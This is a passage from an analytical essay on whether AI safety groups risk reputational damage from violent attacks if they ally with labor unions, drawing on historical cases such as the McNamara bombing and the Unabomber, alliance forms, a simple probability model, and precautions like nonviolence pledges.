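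Other causes contributed to that defeat. California's women had won the vote that October, and business groups had worked hard to register the women likely to oppose a socialist. Nobody can say how Harriman would have done without the guilty pleas, but he had campaigned for months on the claim that the brothers were innocent, and his voters learned just before the election that it was false. He ran again in 1913, lost in the primary, and left to found a socialist colony in the desert.

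Socialists elsewhere were less affected. Their presidential candidate, Eugene Debs, won about 6% of the vote in 1912, the party's best result ever. At its convention that year the party voted to expel anyone who advocated sabotage or violence, and in 1913 it removed Haywood from its national committee. This protected the party from association with radicals, but many of Haywood's supporters left with him, including some of the party's most committed members. Surveys of the general public seldom measure this kind of loss.

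### The Unabomber

Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He belonged to no environmental organization, but some of his complaints about industry resembled those of environmentalists. He also seemed to have chosen two of his last victims, an advertising executive and the president of a timber association, from among the enemies of radical environmentalists.

That impression had some basis, since Kaczynski read radical environmental publications. He said he had killed the advertising executive Thomas Mosser because Mosser's firm had repaired Exxon's reputation after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. That claim about the firm had appeared in the journal of Earth First!, a group whose members blockaded logging roads and some of whose early members had openly recommended sabotaging machinery. Soon after Kaczynski's arrest in April 1996, ABC News reported that he had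 attended an environmental conference in Montana with some Earth First! activists, who said they didn't know him.

Opponents of environmental regulation used the Unabomber case against environmentalists. Ron Arnold, a leader of the "wise use" movement, which defended logging, mining and ranching on public land, put the Unabomber in the subtitle of his 1997 book *EcoTerror* and testified at a congressional hearing on "ecoterrorism" in June 1998. A quiz that circulated on the early internet asked readers whether passages came from Kaczynski's manifesto or from Vice President Al Gore's book on the environment. Critics of AI safety used much the same technique in 2026, when they set the suspect's writings beside Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

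Kaczynski's bombings did little visible harm to mainstream environmental groups. In August 1996, four months after his arrest, a Republican Congress strengthened the laws on drinking water and on pesticides in food, with large majorities from both parties. Al Gore won the popular vote for president in 2000. Nobody seems to have measured how the attacks affected support for organizations such as the Sierra Club, so a small loss may have gone unnoticed. The effect on Earth First! is less clear. Prosecutors cracked down heavily on radical environmentalists in the 2000s, but they were responding to a wave of arsons by the Earth Liberation Front, and Kaczynski's crimes were at most a minor influence.

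Of the three cases, Kaczynski's is the closest to the one that worries safety advocates, because he shared some targets and some language with the groups people blamed but had no organizational ties to them. His case differs in that he worked alone and the police took 17 years to find him. Reporters had his manifesto before the public learned his name, and it showed that he rejected the groups his critics tied him to. A worker who attacked an AI company might leave no such document.

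### Which groups recovered

Three famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the bombings that disrupted a movement and forget the ones that didn't. Still, they show that condemning violence quickly and loudly doesn't determine whether a group survives. Powderly condemned the anarchists, and the Knights fell apart. Gompers pleaded for the anarchists' lives, later defended two guilty bombers for seven months, and led a larger federation afterward than before. Condemnation may still have been right, and it may have kept the Knights from losing even more.

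The benefits members got from their organization mattered more. A carpenter in an AFL union had a contract, a strike fund and a wage rate that depended on his union, so he kept paying dues whatever he thought of dynamite bombings. The AFL could withstand a year of bad press because its strength came from workplaces, not public approval. The Knights of Labor had enrolled people faster than it could win anything for them. The Sierra Club and similar groups had members who cared about particular forests and rivers, and existing laws that officials had to enforce.

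Gompers also benefited from having years to win back the people he had embarrassed, whereas Harriman had four days before an election in which he needed a majority of the vote. A safety group would be similarly vulnerable if an attack came in the week a legislature was due to vote on its bill, even if the public lost interest within a month.

The strength of the tie also mattered, though not in every case. Opponents never found a link between Kaczynski and the large environmental organizations, and their accusations faded. Harriman had publicly and voluntarily tied himself to the McNamaras by serving as their lawyer and vouching for them. Parsons's membership in the Knights was an equally real tie. The AFL's ties to the Iron Workers were closer than either, yet the AFL recovered. A group with a strong base can survive a damaging tie much more easily than one that depends on the goodwill of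 voters or officials.

Safety groups have little of what protected the AFL. Few people depend on them for a wage or a service, and their influence comes largely from donors, experts and officials, who can withdraw their support at short notice. Their protection so far has been closer to the Sierra Club's, in that they share no organization with the attackers and many people support their cause for reasons of their own. A union that had bargained over AI for its members could probably survive the fallout from a worker's attack on a laboratory, but a small institute that had vouched for the same worker the week before might not.

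## How the form of an alliance changes its risks

Safety groups are less able than unions to recover if an ally's supporter commits a violent attack, so it matters how closely they tie themselves to labor. A safety group and a union can campaign for similar laws without any contact, or they can share money, staff and members. Closer ties usually bring more political influence, but they also give critics more to cite after an attack and take longer to undo. Nobody has measured these differences, so any ranking of the forms of alliance depends on judgment and a handful of recent cases.

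| Form | Likely political gain | Exposure if a partner's fringe turns violent | How easily a group can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel campaigns without contact | Small, because lawmakers can satisfy one side and ignore the other | Lowest; critics have only a shared target or slogan | There is nothing to leave |
| Joint statement | Small; it shows breadth but commits nobody to act | Low; two names on one page | Easily, though copies survive |
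| Coalition for one bill | Moderate to large, if the union lobbies hard | Moderate, and worst just before a vote | Easily after the vote, at a high cost before it |
| Shared funding | Depends on the sum | High; payments leave a lasting record | A donor can stop paying but can't undo past spending |
| Shared membership organization | Potentially the largest | Highest; the attacker may be a member | With difficulty, because staff, money and name are shared |

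### Separate campaigns and joint statements

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a Washington group, published a letter dated 16 September in which twenty organizations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. No union signed it. Two weeks later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on AI at work that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored, and the federation declared victory.

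The federation had been pressing Newsom since February. At a news conference with union leaders from four other states, its president, Lorena Gonzalez, and Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO warned that inaction could hurt his presidential ambitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* (2026). Their proposals included human oversight when an employer uses an algorithm to justify firing someone, and 90 days' notice of layoffs linked to AI. Few safety groups could credibly make such a threat. They need unions more than unions need them, which weakens their position in any negotiation over terms.

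The two campaigns overlapped. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen signed both the September letter and the spring letter to Congress from the Economic Policy Institute and its labor partners. Both letters ask Congress to let states go further than federal law. Leigh Phillips asks in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) how labor power and state regulation could form a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers. Separate campaigns could do that, but only if a politician can't break the combined pressure by satisfying one side, as Newsom did in 2024 when he signed the actors' bills and vetoed SB 1047.

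A joint statement helps show that a position has broad support. When the Pro-Human AI Declaration's signatories announced it in March, the Future of Life Institute was also running an $8 million advertising campaign in five states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The advertisements probably reached more voters than the list of signatories did, but the list let the institute point to unions and churches that agreed with it.

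A group can easily withdraw its name from a statement. The Economic Policy Institute added two names to labor's letter after delivering it, and could presumably remove one as quickly. But withdrawing a name the morning after an attack would draw attention to the tie, and archived copies would still show the name.

### A coalition for one bill

The bill a safety group supports largely determines its partners and opponents. A campaign for a moratorium on data centers would set the group against the electricians' union, which has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any such measure, according to *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026, NPR). Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for the union, disputes the common view that data center work is temporary, saying that the union has contracts extending years into the future and that its members will keep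 upgrading the equipment.

Labor is less divided on other measures. In an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people, not AI, to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Safety groups could support a bill on those subjects and ask unions to support a separate bill on dangerous models in return. Each partner would then have to defend only the two bills, not the other's whole program.

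A coalition formed to pass a bill no longer has a purpose once the legislature votes or the governor signs. A group that leaves earlier may cause the bill to fail, so an attack would be most damaging at the end of the session.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, have formed a similar coalition around a lawsuit, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. They asked a San Francisco court to stop five large AI developers from building and releasing new models. No union is a plaintiff. The complaint sets out the groups' shared arguments, so each group can more easily disown what another's supporters do at a rally.

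### Shared money and shared members

The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two Democratic operatives launched it in June 2026 with money from unions, technology workers and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the election cycle, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Its main opponent, Leading the Future, had at least twenty times as much.

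Groups with money can threaten politicians as well as petition them. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a similarly named group, Guardrails Action, warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation. The word "progressive" in that headline would trouble a safety group that also wants Republican votes.

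Super PACs have to disclose their donors, so a union and a safety donor who gave to the same fund would permanently appear together in public records. Money already links some quiet groups to louder ones. According to Goldman, the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, so anyone who blames PauseAI for an attack can trace its funding to the institute.

The American Federation of Teachers has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. A safety group that shared a fund with the union might have to explain those payments to workers who already suspected the group of being close to AI companies.

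No safety group is known to have merged with a union. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has some of the structure a shared organization would need, including more than 50 member organizations, a chief executive and five standing programs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it. But the coalition says its members come from technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research, and doesn't mention labor.

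A union of AI company employees would come closer to combining the two movements. Scott Alexander proposes one in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, and says that a group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff is already helping interested employees. American labor law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, even without a recognized union. Alexander argues that many safety demands qualify, because audits, whistleblower protections and the staffing of safety teams are also workplace matters. Automating AI research is one too, since it would replace the researchers.

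Researchers who went on strike over a purely moral question would lose their legal protection against being fired. Alexander thinks this wouldn't matter much, because a company would struggle to replace a dozen of its best researchers at once. He adds that unions at rival companies could agree to slow research, because antitrust authorities scrutinize deals between unions less closely than deals between firms.

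If he is right, such a union could put pressure on the laboratories without waiting for a law. But its members would be some of the best-paid employees in the world, and it would do little for an illustrator or call-center worker who had lost a job. The union would also be easy to blame if a member sabotaged a training run. The company could call the whole union a security risk, and union officers could not say that the saboteur belonged to another movement.

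### When the gain outweighs the blame

As an illustration, let p be the chance that a safety bill passes if there is no attack. Let q be the chance of a violent attack before the vote, and let c be the fraction by which an attack would reduce p. The bill's chance of passing is p with probability 1 − q and p(1 − c) with probability q, so its overall chance is p(1 − qc).

Suppose a safety group working alone has p = 10% and c = 25%. An alliance with labor raises p, the bill's chance of passing, to 15%, but it also gives critics more to cite after an attack, so c rises to 40%. A weaker alliance also raises c to 40% but raises p only to 10.5%.

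| Chance of an attack (q) | Alone | Strong alliance (p = 15%) | Weak alliance (p = 10.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 9.25% | 13.2% | 9.24% |
| 100% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

The strong alliance is better than working alone even if an attack is certain. The weak alliance is worse once q passes about 29%, where 0.105(1 − 0.40q) equals 0.10(1 − 0.25q). With these levels of blame, an alliance that raises p to 12.5% or more is never worse than working alone.

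The result depends on how much blame the alliance adds. Some blame would fall on safety groups without any alliance, as it did after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. If c were wrongly set at zero for the group working alone, the weak alliance would appear to fail once q passed 12%, when the true figure is 29%. If the alliance added no blame, so that c was 25% either way, any rise in p would make it worthwhile.

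The alliance may also change the chance of an attack, though nobody knows whether it is more likely to raise or lower it. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns about AI can fuel resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behavior. A weak alliance could give angry workers a lawful way to be heard. If that reduced the chance of an attack from 40% to below about 36%, the alliance would do better than working alone. But a weak alliance could also raise expectations and win nothing. If that increased the chance from 20% to more than about 24%, it would do worse.

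The formula also assumes that both campaigns are for the same bill. Anton Leicht expects safety advocates to lose when a broad coalition has to compromise. If labor's support raised the chance of passage from 10% to 15% but the compromise removed a third of the bill's safety value, the gain would disappear, even with no attack.

An estimate of the chance of passing one bill leaves out some costs. An attack could endanger a safety group's staff, especially if workers saw the group as part of a company or a company's defenders blamed the group by name. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts a loss of access to officials, which would damage every later campaign.

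An alliance also creates duties to the workers in it. A union must by law represent people in its workplaces fairly, so it might have to consider the grievance of a worker whom its allies had just condemned. A safety group that had asked for the union's help would then have to choose between standing by the union and protecting itself. It might owe the workers something even if leaving the alliance would better serve its own interests.

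### Precautions and how they have worked

**Nonviolence pledges.** PauseAI forbids violence and lawbreaking, and Holly Elmore told Goldman that it also vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. She expelled Sam Kirchner, which shows that a group can enforce such a rule, but journalists still mentioned his past PauseAI membership when he disappeared the following year. Stop AI also had a nonviolence policy, but it didn't prevent Kirchner from assaulting a colleague.

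A nonviolence pledge gives a group a rule to enforce, but it can't guarantee members' behavior. Enforcing it across an alliance would be harder. One of PauseAI US's organizers told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A safety group couldn't set that condition for a union's members, who joined because of their jobs, but it could ask the union's officers to sign the same pledge.

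**Moderation of open forums.** Moderators at both PauseAI and Stop AI warned Daniel Moreno-Gama months before the firebombing, but neither group knew of any plan. A firm warning may send a person somewhere else.

Moderation was more useful afterward. When commentators called him a "PauseAI activist", PauseAI could answer with a record of what he had and hadn't done there (PauseAI, 2026). Groups that keep complete records can correct a false claim within hours. In an alliance with labor, many conversations would happen out of the safety group's reach. For example, Facebook groups against data centers multiplied between April and July, according to *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the far-left newspaper Workers Vanguard. No safety group moderates them.

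**Reporting threats.** Stop AI reported its own co-founder, Kirchner, who isn't known to have hurt anyone since. According to Futurism, some members thought he was no danger to the public and worried more about his health. The group was still right to report him, because he had committed a violent act and it had a specific fear about what he might do. It got little credit from critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt who, writing in Techdirt, still blamed "doomer rhetoric".

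Workers may regard anyone who reports a colleague to the police as an informer, particularly now that Anthropic's security team has listed activism among the threats it tracks. Alliance partners could agree in advance to report a named target, a weapon or a plan, but not angry talk about bosses.

No coalition of safety groups and unions is known to have published agreed conditions for leaving. The AFL-CIO provides a precedent, though it concerned corruption, not violence. In 1957 the federation adopted codes of ethical practice, and that December it expelled the Teamsters for breaking them. It lost roughly a tenth of its members, while the Teamsters kept growing and didn't rejoin for thirty years. Despite the expulsion, Congress passed a law in 1959 regulating the internal affairs of all unions, including honest ones.

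The hard part is deciding what should trigger a departure. If partners had to leave as soon as police accused a member, they would abandon innocent people. Waiting for a conviction would not have helped the American Federation of Labor, which defended the McNamara brothers until the day they pleaded guilty. A better trigger would be a partner's own conduct, such as refusing to condemn an attack or praising the attacker. The agreement should also settle who may use the coalition's name and what happens to its money.

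Safety groups can condemn every attack, whatever its motive. On the day of the firebombing, before prosecutors had filed charges, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate about AI, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI also condemned the attack. Commentators still blamed AI's critics, but they had to argue that the condemnations were insufficient, which is a weaker accusation than they could have made if the groups had stayed silent. Condemning every attack also means a group doesn't have to guess the motive, which the Indianapolis police still didn't know six months after the shooting there.

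A quick condemnation can lose a group support among workers because it can look like siding with employers. There is no direct evidence of how workers would react to one from a safety group, but there are signs that some would be suspicious. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from their own members. Gonzalez rejects "working with bosses who want no guardrails". Workers Vanguard jokes that nothing has united Americans like hatred of data centers since Luigi Mangione revealed a shared hatred of healthcare executives. Readers who enjoyed that joke might not welcome a statement that expressed sympathy for a chief executive and ignored layoffs.

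The wording of a condemnation can reduce the problem. A group could have condemned the Ontario warehouse fire first for endangering the people on shift. It could also have said that low pay was a legitimate complaint and that the accused man deserved a fair trial, without suggesting that the complaint excused the fire. A group that had already supported warehouse workers over pay would be more convincing than one that first mentioned them after the fire.
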